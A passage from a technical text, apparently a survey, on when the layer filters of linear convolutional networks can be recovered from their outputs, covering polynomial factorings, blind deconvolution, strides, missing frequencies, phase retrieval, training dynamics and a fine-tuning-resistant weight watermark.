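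The coefficients of the product of two such polynomials are the sums Σⱼ w₁[j] · w₂[m − j], which are the entries of w₁ ∗ w₂. Stacking layers of stride 1 therefore multiplies their polynomials. For example, the filters (1, 2) and (3, 1) become x + 2 and 3x + 1, and their product 3x² + 7x + 2 gives the end-to-end filter (3, 7, 2).

If the first weight is zero, the polynomial's degree drops and no longer gives the filter's width. Kohn and colleagues avoid this by adding a second variable y so that every term has degree k − 1. The filter (0, 1, 2) then becomes xy + 2y², and the zero first weight appears as a factor of y. One variable is enough for most of the examples below.

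The DFT evaluates this polynomial at N points. Let ω = e^(2πi/N). The powers 1, ω, ω², …, ωᴺ⁻¹ are the Nth roots of unity, the complex numbers whose Nth power is 1, and they lie evenly spaced on the unit circle. Substituting x = ωᵏ into the polynomial of a filter of width K and comparing with the definition of the DFT gives

ŵ[k] = ω^(−k(K−1)) · W(ωᵏ).

The factor in front has magnitude 1 and only corrects for the order in which the polynomial lists the weights, so a filter blocks frequency k exactly when ωᵏ is a root of its polynomial. For example, (1, −3, 2) has the polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2). Since ω⁰ = 1 is a root, the filter blocks frequency 0, which is consistent with its weights adding up to zero.

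Since K values determine a polynomial of degree K − 1, any K gains of a width-K filter fix the other N − K.

Wrap-around corresponds to setting xᴺ equal to 1. Every polynomial with no root among the N roots of unity then has an inverse, so it divides every other polynomial and we learn nothing from factoring. This is the full-width case again. When the end-to-end filter fits inside the signal, no wrap-around occurs and ordinary factoring applies. The rest of this section assumes that the filter fits and that each layer has one channel.

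### Why there are finitely many factorings

In a linear convolutional network with stride 1 and fixed filter widths k₁, …, k_L, two sets of layer filters are equivalent up to scaling if each filter in one is a constant κₗ times the corresponding filter in the other, with κ₁ · κ₂ · … · κ_L = 1. Kohn and colleagues (2022, Lemma 5.7) show that the fiber of any nonzero end-to-end filter, meaning all the sets of layer filters that produce it, consists of finitely many equivalence classes. They also show that within each class, either every point is a critical point of the loss (where its gradient is zero) or none is.

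The proof of finiteness uses unique factorization. Every nonzero real polynomial is a product of real linear and quadratic factors, with one linear factor for each real root and one quadratic factor for each pair of complex-conjugate roots. These factors are irreducible, meaning they cannot be split further over the reals, and they are unique apart from order and constant multiples.

Let V be the end-to-end polynomial and suppose V = W₁ · W₂ · … · W_L. Every irreducible factor of a layer's polynomial Wₗ also divides V, so each Wₗ is a constant times a product of some of V's irreducible factors, with degrees adding up to kₗ − 1. Together the layers use every factor of V once. Since V has finitely many factors, there are finitely many ways to distribute them among the layers. Two sets of filters with the same distribution differ only by a constant in each layer, and these constants must multiply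 to 1 because both products equal V. The same argument covers filters that begin with zeros when the second variable y is included.

Each class splits into 2ᴸ⁻¹ disconnected pieces because the constants can have any signs that make their product positive. Kohn and colleagues therefore count four curves for two width-2 filters whose end-to-end polynomial has two different real roots, two for each order of the factors.

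The proof doubles as a method for listing every equivalent set of short filters:

1. Find the roots of the end-to-end polynomial, keeping complex-conjugate roots together.
2. List every way of giving layer l roots with a total degree of kₗ − 1.
3. Multiply out each layer's factors to get its weights, and multiply one layer by the leading coefficient of V.

Noise in the measured end-to-end filter shifts the roots, so in practice the listed filters are approximate.

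### A worked example with six factorings

Take w₁ = (1, −3, 2) and w₂ = (1, −7, 12). Their polynomials are (x − 1)(x − 2) and (x − 3)(x − 4), so the end-to-end polynomial has the roots 1, 2, 3 and 4:

(1, −3, 2) ∗ (1, −7, 12) = (1, −10, 35, −50, 24)

A width-3 filter takes two roots. There are six ways to choose two of the four roots for the first layer, and the second layer gets the other two:

| Roots in first layer | First filter | Second filter |
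|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, −3, 2) | (1, −7, 12) |
| 1 and 3 | (1, −4, 3) | (1, −6, 8) |
| 1 and 4 | (1, −5, 4) | (1, −5, 6) |
| 2 and 3 | (1, −5, 6) | (1, −5, 4) |
| 2 and 4 | (1, −6, 8) | (1, −4, 3) |
| 3 and 4 | (1, −7, 12) | (1, −3, 2) |

Every pair in the table has the same end-to-end filter, and by the lemma, the only other pairs of width-3 filters that do are rescalings of these. In the second row, for instance, the middle entry of (1, −4, 3) ∗ (1, −6, 8) is 8 + 24 + 3 = 35, which matches the middle entry of the end-to-end filter.

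Going from the first row to the second multiplies the first layer's polynomial by

(x − 1)(x − 3) / ((x − 1)(x − 2)) = (x − 3)/(x − 2)

and the second layer's by the reciprocal. This is the exchange of an invertible kernel from the full-width case. The kernel's gain at frequency k is (ωᵏ − 3)/(ωᵏ − 2), which is never zero or infinite because 2 and 3 are not on the unit circle.

The kernel itself is long. On a signal of length 5, the shortest that holds the end-to-end filter, it is

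g = (47, 1, 2, 4, 8)/31, with inverse g⁻¹ = (161, −1, −3, −9, −27)/242.

Convolving g with (1, −3, 2, 0, 0) gives

- position 0: (47 − 24 + 8)/31 = 1
- position 1: (1 − 141 + 16)/31 = −4
- position 2: (2 − 3 + 94)/31 = 3
- position 3: (4 − 6 + 2)/31 = 0
- position 4: (8 − 12 + 4)/31 = 0

The tail of g doubles at each step, and a filter with the root 2 cancels a doubling sequence. Likewise, the tail of g⁻¹ triples at each step, and the root 3 in the second filter cancels it, leaving (1, −6, 8, 0, 0). Applying g to a filter without the root 2 would produce a filter as long as the signal.

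With circular boundaries, invertible kernels link the first three rows of the table to one another, and likewise the last three, but they cannot link the two groups. The root 1 is a root of unity, so whichever layer holds it blocks frequency 0, and an invertible kernel cannot move that blocked frequency to the other layer. For short filters, distributing the roots is the safer method, because a search over invertible kernels that starts from the first row would miss the last three pairs.

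### Complex roots and repeated roots

The filters (1, −2, 2) and (1, −4, 5) have roots 1 ± i and 2 ± i, respectively, and their end-to-end filter is (1, −6, 15, −18, 10). It again has four different roots, but only two ordered real factorings, the original pair and the same pair in reverse order.

This is because a real polynomial with the root 1 + i also has the root 1 − i, so a real filter must have both or neither. If the first layer had the roots 1 + i and 2 + i, its filter would be (1, −3 − 2i, 1 + 3i), which is not real. A network with complex weights could use such filters, so it would have six factorings here as well.

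Kohn and colleagues list nine patterns of real, complex and repeated roots for polynomials of degree 4. Distributing the roots in each pattern gives the following numbers of ordered real factorings, up to rescaling:

| Roots of the end-to-end polynomial | Widths 3 and 3 | Widths 4 and 2 | Four filters of width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different real roots | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| One double and two single real roots | 4 | 3 | 12 |
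| Two double real roots | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| One triple and one single real root | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One quadruple real root | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two different real roots, one complex pair | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One double real root, one complex pair | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two different complex pairs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same complex pair twice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that the network cannot produce such an end-to-end filter. Kohn and colleagues prove that, at stride 1, a network can produce an end-to-end filter exactly when the filter's polynomial has at least as many real roots, counted with multiplicity, as the network has filters of even width. Each filter of even width has a polynomial of odd degree, which always has a real root. Someone who has measured an end-to-end filter can use this rule to reject a guess about the widths. For example, if the polynomial has no real roots, the filters cannot have widths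 4 and 2.

Only the three patterns with four different roots are generic, and each occurs on a set of positive measure. The generic number of alternatives for two real width-3 filters therefore depends on their weights. A width-3 filter has complex roots when w[1]² < 4·w[0]·w[2]. If at least one of the two filters has complex roots, the outputs determine the pair up to rescaling and exchange. If both have real roots, there are usually further alternatives.

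Repeated roots are exceptional, but some familiar hand-designed filters have them. The filter (1, 2, 1) blurs a signal and has a double root at −1. The filter (1, −2, 1) takes second differences and has a double root at 1. Applying the blur and then the second difference gives the end-to-end filter (1, 0, −2, 0, 1), and so does applying the edge detector (1, 0, −1) twice. The first hidden signal is a blurred copy of the input in the first network and a map of edges in the second.

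The number of factorings grows quickly with depth. If all the roots are real and different, the end-to-end filter of L layers of width 3 has (2L)!/2ᴸ ordered factorings, which is 90 for three layers and 113,400 for five.

### Zero-swapping in blind deconvolution

Blind deconvolution is the same problem as recovering two short filters at stride 1, though engineers in this field usually call the roots zeros. Walk, Jung and colleagues (2017), in *Blind Deconvolution with Additional Autocorrelations via Convex Programs*, distinguish trivial ambiguities, which rescale the two signals by reciprocal constants, from non-trivial ones, which move zeros between the signals. Their signals are complex, so the two zeros of a conjugate pair can belong to different signals.

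Their paper also bounds the number of ways to assign the zeros. For signals of lengths L₁ and L₂ whose product has D zeros, the lower bound is min(D + 1, L₁, L₂) and the upper bound is 2ᴰ. For filters that use their full width, the upper bound is loose and the lower bound can fail. Two width-3 filters have D = 4, so the bounds are 3 and 16. Each filter has exactly two of the four zeros, so there are at most six assignments. There can also be fewer than three, since (x − 1)⁴ factors into two width-3 filters only as (1, −2, 1) ∗ (1, −2, 1).

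Non-trivial ambiguities are normal in one dimension. *Fundamental Limits of Blind Deconvolution Part I* (Choudhary and Mitra, 2014) shows that almost no pair of real signals of even length can be identified up to scaling from their convolution without further information. The proof analyses matrices of rank two, but polynomials give a shorter proof. A real signal of even length corresponds to a polynomial of odd degree, which has at least one real root. Swapping a real root of one polynomial with a real root of the other gives a new pair of signals with the same convolution. The new pair is a rescaling of the old one only if the two roots are equal.

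The restriction to even lengths is necessary. For filters of widths 3 and 2, Achour and colleagues note that an end-to-end polynomial with three different real roots has three factorings, but one with a single real root and a complex pair has only one. In the second case, the width-2 filter must take the real root and the width-3 filter the complex pair. The filter pairs in this case fill a set of positive measure and are identifiable up to scaling.

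Choudhary and Mitra illustrate the ambiguity with signals of lengths 11 and 7. As polynomials, the first pair is (x² + 1)(x⁸ + 1) and x²(x⁴ + 1). Swapping the factors x² + 1 and x² gives the second pair, x²(x⁸ + 1) and (x² + 1)(x⁴ + 1). They then combine these signals, using the sines and cosines of two angles θ and φ, to produce an infinite family of examples, which they describe as a rotational ambiguity. As polynomials, these examples also differ by a factor exchange, which replaces (x² + 1)cos θ − x² sin θ in one signal with the same expression with φ in place of θ.

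The framework of Li and colleagues requires uniqueness only up to a chosen group of transformations. It also covers short filters, because padding both signals with zeros turns ordinary convolution into circular convolution with a known limit on where the nonzero weights can lie. Rescaling and exchange are enough for (1, −2, 2) and (1, −4, 5), but not for (1, −3, 2) and (1, −7, 12), where adding a fixed list of invertible kernels would not help either. The kernel (x − 3)/(x − 2) preserves the widths only if the first filter has the root 2 and the second has the root 3, so the list of permitted kernels changes from one pair to the next.

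Outside knowledge can remove the non-trivial ambiguities if it shows which zeros belong to which signal. For example, Walk and colleagues describe one signal with all its zeros inside the unit circle and another with all of them outside. Knowing only that the signals share no zeros is not enough, as the six factorings above show. Walk and colleagues therefore also measure each signal's autocorrelation (its convolution with its own reversed, complex-conjugated copy). If the signals share no zeros and there is no noise, a convex optimisation program then recovers both exactly. For a network, those measurements would give the size of each layer's gain at every frequency, which the network's outputs do not give.

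### Two-dimensional filters

Filters for images are much less ambiguous. A two-dimensional filter becomes a polynomial in two variables, one for each direction, and stacking layers of stride 1 again multiplies the polynomials. Almost every polynomial in two variables is irreducible, whereas every real polynomial in one variable of degree 3 or more splits into real factors of lower degree.

The 2 × 2 filter with rows (a, b) and (c, d) shows why. Its polynomial is axz + bx + cz + d, and it can split only into a factor in x and a factor in z:

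(px + q)(rz + s) = pr·xz + ps·x + qr·z + qs

This requires ad = bc, and weights drawn at random satisfy that equation with probability zero.

Achour and colleagues use irreducibility to prove a uniqueness theorem for linear convolutional networks in two or more dimensions. If every filter is wider than one position in at least two directions, almost every end-to-end filter the network can produce comes from only one set of layer filters, up to rescaling and possibly the order of the layers. For generic weights, each layer's polynomial is irreducible, so it has no smaller factors that could move to another layer, and factoring the end-to-end polynomial returns the layers' polynomials.

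The condition on widths matters because a 1 × 3 filter is one-dimensional, so two consecutive 1 × 3 layers of stride 1 have the same two or six factorings as before.

Separable filters, which are products of a row filter and a column filter, are an exception to the theorem that people often design on purpose. Consider these two pairs of 2 × 2 filters, with rows separated by semicolons:

- the blur (1, 1; 1, 1) followed by the checkerboard (1, −1; −1, 1)
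- (1, −1; 1, −1), which detects vertical edges, followed by (1, 1; −1, −1), which detects horizontal ones

Both pairs give the end-to-end filter (1, 0, −1; 0, 0, 0; −1, 0, 1), because the factors of its polynomial (x + 1)(x − 1)(z + 1)(z − 1) can be split between the two filters in either way. So a set of measure zero can contain the filters an investigator most expects to find. Investigators should check whether the recovered filters are separable or nearly so before relying on the theorem.

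The networks for which this factorization is unique cannot produce every end-to-end filter. Two 2 × 2 filters have eight weights, but scaling one filter up and the other down by the same factor leaves the end-to-end filter unchanged. The end-to-end filters therefore form a seven-dimensional set, whereas 3 × 3 filters have nine free weights. Kohn and colleagues computed 39 equations, each of degree 6, that define the smallest algebraic set containing these end-to-end filters. If a measured 3 × 3 filter violates any of them by more than the measurement error, the network does not consist of two single-channel 2 × 2 layers.

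### Strides above one

Strides have a similar effect in one dimension. A stride of s in the first layer spaces out the second layer's weights, so the second layer's polynomial contains only powers of xˢ:

V(x) = W₂(xˢ) · W₁(x)

*Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Montúfar and colleagues, 2023) calls a factor of the form axˢ + b an s-hyperroot. Unless a or b is zero, it has s complex roots evenly spaced on a circle around the origin. For s = 2, the roots are r and −r. The roots assigned to the second layer must form complete hyperroots.

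There is usually only one way to divide the roots between the layers. A first filter drawn at random contains no complete hyperroot, since for stride 2 it would need two roots that sum to exactly zero. The end-to-end polynomial then has only k₂ − 1 hyperroots, counted with multiplicity, which must all belong to the second layer, and the remaining roots belong to the first. The 2023 paper proves that, at any depth, generic filters are identifiable up to rescaling if every stride before the last layer exceeds one.

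For widths 3 and 2 with a first stride of 2, Achour and colleagues give a formula for the filters. If the end-to-end filter v has nonzero entries v[1] and v[3], then up to rescaling

w₁ = (v[0]/v[1], 1, v[4]/v[3]) and w₂ = (v[1], v[3]).

For example, (1, −3, 2) and (1, −4) combine to v = (1, −3, −2, 12, −8). The formula returns w₁ = (−1/3, 1, −2/3) and w₂ = (−3, 12), which are the original filters multiplied by −1/3 and −3. The end-to-end polynomial has roots 1, 2, 2 and −2. The second layer's polynomial, x² − 4, has no x term, so its roots add up to zero. Only 2 and −2 do, so they must belong to the second layer, and 1 and the other 2 to the first.

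The formula fails when v[1] and v[3] are both zero, which happens when the middle weight of the first filter is zero. The first layer's polynomial is then a hyperroot too, and the layers can exchange factors. For example, the pair (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1) gives the end-to-end filter (2, 0, 5, 0, 2), and so does the pair (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2).

No such exceptions arise if the stride is at least as large as the first filter's width, because that filter is then too short to contain a hyperroot. Its windows do not overlap, so the end-to-end filter is a row of copies of w₁, each multiplied by one weight of w₂, and both filters can be read off up to a constant. For example, with stride 2, (1, 2) and (3, 1) give (3, 6, 1, 2), which is 3·(1, 2) followed by 1·(1, 2).

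Many networks use a stride above one only in some layers. Kohn and colleagues analyse these by merging neighbouring layers that have no such stride between them into a single wider layer. For generic weights, the merged filters are unique up to rescaling, and roots can be redistributed only within each merged group. For example, six layers of width 3 have 12!/2⁶ = 7,484,400 ordered factorings when every stride is 1 and all roots are real and distinct. A stride of 2 in the third layer splits the network into two groups of three layers, each with at most 90 factorings, so at most 8,100 remain for generic weights.

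As with images, the end-to-end filters satisfy conditions that we can use to test the assumed architecture. For widths 3 and 2 with a first stride of 2, the entries (A, B, C, D, E) must satisfy AD² + B²E = BCD and C² ≥ 4AE. The example (1, −3, −2, 12, −8) satisfies both, since 144 − 72 = 72 and 4 ≥ −32.

### Layer order

Reordering single-channel linear layers at stride 1 does not change the output, in any number of dimensions. An investigator who does not know the layers' widths therefore cannot tell from the outputs which filter comes first, even when the filters themselves are unique. Knowing the widths determines the order for generic two-dimensional filters of different sizes, because a 5 × 5 filter cannot fit in a 3 × 3 layer. Filters of equal size remain interchangeable, so four 3 × 3 layers have 24 possible orders.

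A stride greater than one between two layers usually fixes the order of their filters. Achour and colleagues show that, for generic filters in two or more dimensions, two layers can exchange filters without changing the end-to-end filter if and only if the filters have the same size and, in every direction where they are wider than one position, the strides of the earlier layer and any layers between the two equal one. In one dimension, exchanging (1, 2) and (3, 1) across a stride of 2 changes the end-to-end filter from (3, 6, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 6, 2).

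## Which kernel differences the outputs can show

The comparisons so far assume that an investigator can feed the network any input and read every output value. In practice, the available inputs often lack some frequencies, and some networks output only a total over all positions. Both limits hide differences between kernels.

### The energy of a change

Take a linear network with one channel, circular boundaries and stride 1, and change one layer's kernel from w to w + d. Let r̂[k] be the product of the other layers' gains at frequency k. By the convolution theorem, the output for an input x changes by a signal u with

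û[k] = r̂[k] · d̂[k] · x̂[k].

The energy of u is the sum of its squared values. Writing out the squared DFT gives

Σₖ |û[k]|² = Σₙ Σₘ u[n] · u[m] · Σₖ e^(−2πik(n−m)/N).

The last sum is N when n = m and zero otherwise, so the right-hand side is N times the energy (this is Parseval's theorem). Averaging over the inputs gives

average energy = (1/N) Σₖ |d̂[k]|² · |r̂[k]|² · S[k],

where the input power S[k] is the average of |x̂[k]|².

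No term is negative, so the terms cannot cancel, and two kernels are indistinguishable on these inputs exactly when every term is zero. The term for a given frequency is zero when the kernels have the same gain there, another layer blocks that frequency, or the inputs have no power at it.

If several layers change at once, the formula applies to the end-to-end filter, with d = v′ − v and r̂[k] = 1. The outputs determine the product of the L layers' gains at each frequency where the inputs have power. At any other frequency, all L gains are free, so each frequency missing from the inputs adds one dimension to the set of equivalent full-width filters (counting k and N − k separately).

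With several input channels, the inputs must also vary independently across channels. If a first layer built for colour images receives only greyscale ones, its three input channels are identical, and its outputs reveal only the sum of the three kernels.

### Inputs without the highest frequency

On a signal of length 8, the highest frequency is 4, the alternating signal c = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). Its DFT is 8 at frequency 4 and zero elsewhere. Adding c/2 to the kernel (3, 7, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives

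(3.5, 6.5, 2.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

The two kernels look very different, but both give the output (3, 10, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the input (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has no power at frequency 4. Adding any other multiple of c to the kernel would also leave this output unchanged.

The impulse has power 1 at every frequency, so it separates the kernels. The formula gives an energy of 4²/8 = 2, which matches the sum of the eight squared differences of 0.25 each. With the input (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the power at frequency 4 is only 0.01 and the energy falls to 0.02, which measurement noise could easily hide.

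*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) describes the same effect in kernels for resizing photographs. A camera's optics act as a convolution whose gain can be zero over a band of frequencies. Resizing kernels that agree with the camera must all have the same gains at the frequencies it passes. In the band it blocks, their gains can take any value, as long as the kernels still suppress the extra copies of the spectrum that sampling creates.

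In one of Shocher's examples, the camera passes the lowest 60 per cent of the frequencies that the pixel grid can represent. Several kernels for enlarging an image threefold then have different weights but give the same output, although kernels that let the spectral copies through give a different output. If the camera passes essentially every frequency, only one consistent enlarging kernel remains. Shocher's standard choice sets to zero the free gains, which the data do not determine. Anyone who reports a kernel recovered from band-limited inputs needs a similar convention.

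How much one missing frequency matters depends on what else is known about the unknown signal. *Identifiability and Stability of Generative Drifting in the Companion-Elliptic Kernel Family* (Lee and Chun, 2026) proves that a probability distribution blurred by a kernel determines the original if and only if the zeros of the kernel's Fourier transform contain no open set, which in one dimension means no interval. Isolated zeros lose no information because the Fourier transform of a probability distribution is continuous, so neighbouring frequencies determine the missing value. The gains of a full-width filter have no such continuity, so a single missing frequency can hide a difference. For short filters, the gains at different frequencies constrain one another.

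### Short filters: enough frequencies, but sometimes barely

The gains of a width-K filter at any K frequencies determine its gains at all other frequencies. Inputs with power at any K frequencies are therefore enough to determine the filter, however long the signal is, as long as no other layer blocks those frequencies.

In a real signal of length N, a wave at frequency k also has power at N − k, written −k below. A constant and one wave therefore supply three frequencies, which is enough to determine a width-3 filter. The wave alone is not enough. For example, on a signal of length 8, two kernels that differ by (1, −√2, 1) give the same output for a wave at frequency 1, because the difference has its two roots at frequencies 1 and −1.

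Adding a constant to the inputs reveals this difference, but the effect is small because the difference has a gain of 2 − √2, or about 0.586, at frequency 0. When the inputs have power 1 at frequencies −1, 0 and 1, the difference produces an output energy of 0.586²/8 ≈ 0.043. With power 1 at all eight frequencies, the energy would be 4, about 93 times as much.

The condition number measures this weakness. Among differences of equal size, it compares the one that changes the visible gains most with the one that changes them least. For a width-3 filter:

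| Signal length | Frequencies with power | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3, 0, 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −1, 0, 1 | 12 |
| 32 | −1, 0, 1 | 230 |

Widely spaced frequencies determine the filter well, but neighbouring ones determine it poorly, especially on longer signals, where slow waves are almost constant across three positions. In the second row, the kernel difference that changes the outputs least is proportional to (1, −1.636, 1).

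For wide filters the problem can be severe. Shah and Urschel (2026), in *On the exponential rate of the condition number of Fourier submatrices*, find the exact growth rate when a filter of width K is observed at K neighbouring frequencies. For K = αN, the logarithm of the condition number is

(2N/π) ∫₀^(απ/2) log cot φ dφ − ½ log N,

up to an error that stays bounded as N grows with α fixed. The worst case is α = ½, where the condition number grows roughly like 1.79ᴺ. For a width-32 filter on a signal of length 64, that is around 10¹⁵, so ordinary double-precision arithmetic would leave hardly a correct digit in the least visible combination of weights.

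Having more frequencies than weights helps, but a gap in the spectrum still makes the weights harder to recover accurately. *How exponentially ill-conditioned are contiguous submatrices of the Fourier matrix?* (Barnett, 2020) gives an earlier lower bound. For K weights and q neighbouring frequencies, the condition number grows at least like exp((π/2)(min(K, q) − Kq/N)). If the inputs cover only the lower half of the spectrum, each extra weight multiplies this bound by about 2.2. The bound omits slower-growing factors, so it describes the trend better than the value for a 3-weight filter.

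The guarantee that K frequencies are enough also requires the weights to be adjacent. Dilated filters leave gaps between their weights, and Shah and Urschel note that submatrices with gaps can be singular when N is not prime. For example, on a signal of length 8, the frequencies 0 and 4 do not determine the two unknown weights of a dilated filter (a, 0, b), because the difference (1, 0, −1) vanishes at both frequencies.

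### Outputs summed over positions

Many image classifiers average each channel over all positions before the final layer. Suppose that a linear layer y = w ∗ x comes directly before this step. The sum of a signal is its DFT at frequency 0, so

Σₙ y[n] = ŷ[0] = ŵ[0] · x̂[0] = (Σⱼ w[j]) · (Σₙ x[n]).

The total of the outputs depends on the kernel only through the sum of its weights. The kernels (3, 7, 2), (1, 5, 6) and (12, 0, 0) each sum to 12, so they give the same total for any input. Fixing the sum of a width-K kernel still leaves K − 1 weights free to vary. In a stack of linear layers, the total depends on the kernels only through the product of their sums.

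Summing the squared responses keeps more information. By Parseval's theorem,

Σₙ y[n]² = (1/N) Σₖ |ŵ[k]|² · |x̂[k]|².

The output depends on the kernel only through its power spectrum, |ŵ[k]|², so the phase of each gain can't be recovered. If the inputs are unrestricted, the whole power spectrum can be. The input cos(2πkn/N) gives the output (N/2) · |ŵ[k]|² for any k other than 0 and N/2, and N · |ŵ[k]|² for those two, so one such wave for each frequency from 0 to N/2 is enough.

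Shifting the input does not change this sum. Among inputs of equal energy, a wave at the frequency where |ŵ[k]| is largest gives the largest sum, so even a random kernel selects a frequency. *When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020) cites work by Saxe and colleagues to suggest that frequency selectivity and shift invariance together explain why random weights work well for recognising objects.

### Kernels with the same power spectrum

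Two full-width kernels with the same power spectrum differ by an all-pass kernel, because the ratio of their gains has size one wherever it is defined. *Numerical methods for phase retrieval* (2012) explains this for signals in general. On a signal of length 8, a kernel whose gains are all nonzero has three free phases, at frequencies 1 to 3, and two free signs, at frequencies 0 and 4. Infinitely many kernels therefore give the same sum of squares for every input.

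Short filters have only finitely many alternatives. Suppose that N ≥ 2K − 1, so that the filter's autocorrelation fits inside the signal without wrapping round. The power spectrum then determines the autocorrelation and hence the size of the gain at every frequency, including those between the N sampled ones. Xia and Xu (2026), in *Fourier Phase Retrieval for Finite Unions of Intervals*, prove that two real filters agree in this way exactly when one can be turned into the other as follows:

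1. Factor the filter's polynomial into two real polynomials, R₁ and R₂.
2. Reverse the order of R₂'s coefficients and multiply the factors again.
3. If desired, shift the result or change its sign.

Reversing a real filter conjugates each gain and adds a phase, so the gain's magnitude does not change. The "only if" part of the proof is harder because the factors in the complex version of the theorem can separate a root from its conjugate. Xia and Xu show that, for real filters, one can always regroup these factors into real ones.

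The filter (3, 7, 2) is (1, 2) ∗ (3, 1). Reversing the second factor gives (1, 2) ∗ (1, 3) = (1, 5, 6). Both filters have squared weights that add up to 62, products of neighbouring weights that add up to 35, and end weights with the product 6. These three numbers are the whole autocorrelation. Including the two reversed filters, the width-3 filters with this power spectrum are

(3, 7, 2), (2, 7, 3), (1, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 1),

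and their negatives.

Reversing a factor replaces each of its roots by the reciprocal. A width-K filter with nonzero end weights has K − 1 roots, so there are at most 2^(K−1) choices, the bound Walk and colleagues give. *The geometry of ambiguity in one-dimensional phase retrieval* (2018) gives half as many because it treats a signal and its reversed conjugate as the same. Real filters can have fewer choices because the two roots of a conjugate pair must be replaced together.

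Xia and Xu also show that the result is more than a shifted, reversed or negated copy exactly when neither R₁ nor R₂ equals its own reversal up to sign and shift. A width-2 filter therefore has no further alternatives. A width-3 filter with nonzero end weights has them only if both roots are real and neither is 1 or −1. The blur (1, 2, 1) is therefore determined up to sign and shift, because both its roots are −1. Roots that are reciprocals of each other still allow alternatives. For example, (1, −2.5, 1), with roots 2 and ½, has the same power spectrum as (0.5, −2, 2).

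In a linear stack, losing the phase adds to the factoring ambiguity, because reversing any single layer's filter leaves the power spectrum unchanged. Recovery is again easier for images. *The geometry of ambiguity in one-dimensional phase retrieval* notes that the power spectrum determines almost every two-dimensional signal up to trivial changes.

Knowing the kernel's form can also help identify it. Xia and Xu prove that the power spectrum determines a function equal to 1 on one or two intervals and 0 elsewhere, up to shift and reflection. For every larger number of intervals, they construct pairs of functions that have the same power spectrum but are not shifts or reflections of each other.

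### What gradient descent leaves untouched

Training data can leave frequencies undetermined in the same way as test inputs. Let δ[i] be the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's output y[i]. The gradient for weight j is Σᵢ δ[i] · x[i − j], and its DFT is

δ̂[k] multiplied by the complex conjugate of x̂[k].

If no training input has power at frequency k, this product is always zero, and gradient descent leaves a full-width kernel's gain there at its initial value. The later layers affect only δ, so the argument holds for the first layer of any network. Gunasekar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole linear networks with full-width filters, showing that gradient descent on the weights is equivalent to gradient descent on the Fourier gains. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts will therefore usually keep different gains at the frequencies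 missing from the inputs.

The unseen gains depend on the training rule. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights at each step, pulls these gains towards zero. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, can change them because this rescaling mixes frequencies.

Training changes the kernel's gain slowly at frequencies where the inputs have little power. For a single full-width layer trained on half the squared error, each step with learning rate η multiplies the error in the gain at frequency k by 1 − ηS[k], where S[k] is the input power at that frequency. A frequency with a hundredth of the power therefore needs about a hundred times as many steps. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) divides the gradient at each frequency by the typical size of the images' component there. Training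 then converged at least ten times faster, with the same final result.

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, derive a similar law for linear networks that remove noise from data. For data with mean zero, the error in a component with variance λ shrinks at a rate proportional to λ + σ², where σ² is the variance of the added noise. Because the added noise gives every component some power, none stays at its initial value. They find that full-width convolution speeds up learning but keeps the bias towards high-variance components, while short filters behave differently.

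*Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) finds that the kernel of a linear convolutional network picks up only the dominant frequencies of each main pattern in the data, whether those frequencies are low or high.

### A watermark in the unseen frequencies

A short filter cannot keep its unseen gains fixed so easily, because its few weights affect every frequency. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, calculate how the frequencies mix, for circular boundaries and stride 1. In one dimension, a gradient step changes the gain of a width-K filter at frequency k by a weighted sum over all input frequencies k′. The weight has size

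|sin(πK(k − k′)/N) / sin(π(k − k′)/N)|,

which is K when k = k′ and zero when k − k′ is a multiple of N/K but not of N.

If the inputs are constant, only k′ = 0 contributes, so the gains at frequencies N/K, 2N/K and so on never change. A constant input gives every weight the same gradient, and adding the same number to all K weights doesn't affect those gains. Tang and colleagues prove this for images, where a gain stays fixed if the frequency in either direction is one of these multiples.

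The paper states that when inputs contain only low frequencies, the gains at the nearest whole-number frequencies stay approximately fixed, but it gives no error bound. For K = 3, the formula shows how rough this approximation can be. On a signal of length 9, an input at frequency 1 affects the gain at frequency 3 with weight 1.35, out of a maximum of 3. On a signal of length 32, inputs at frequencies −1, 0 and 1 affect the gain at frequency 11 with weight at most 0.41.

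Tang and colleagues use these stable gains to mark a network's ownership. They add a module beside the main network that removes high frequencies from its input and then applies 256 filters of size 3 × 3. The module keeps nine frequencies (−1, 0 and 1 in each direction), and each filter has nine weights per channel, so the low-pass inputs can affect every combination of weights. The watermark relies on combinations that they affect only weakly.

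The team trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101. They counted a watermark gain as preserved if its vector of channel values had a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with the original. All the gains met this threshold in all four cases. Accuracy after fine-tuning was slightly higher with the watermark than without it, for example 94.12 per cent compared with 93.03 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

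The detection test compares weights, so the owner needs access to the suspect network's filters. Querying the network would be a poor substitute, because the module removes the watermark frequencies before its filters act on them.

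## Which equivalent filters training selects

Each training run ends with one of the equivalent sets of layer filters. A penalty on large weights and gradient descent both narrow down which one.

### A penalty on squared weights

Many training runs add λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, for some constant λ. Take L full-width layers with one channel and circular boundaries, and write ‖w‖² for the sum of a filter's squared weights. By Parseval's theorem,

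Σₗ ‖wₗ‖² = (1/N) Σₖ Σₗ |ŵₗ[k]|².

We can therefore minimise the penalty one frequency at a time. At frequency k, the sizes of the L gains must multiply to |v̂[k]|, where v is the end-to-end filter. The arithmetic mean of their squares is at least the geometric mean, so

Σₗ |ŵₗ[k]|² ≥ L · |v̂[k]|^(2/L),

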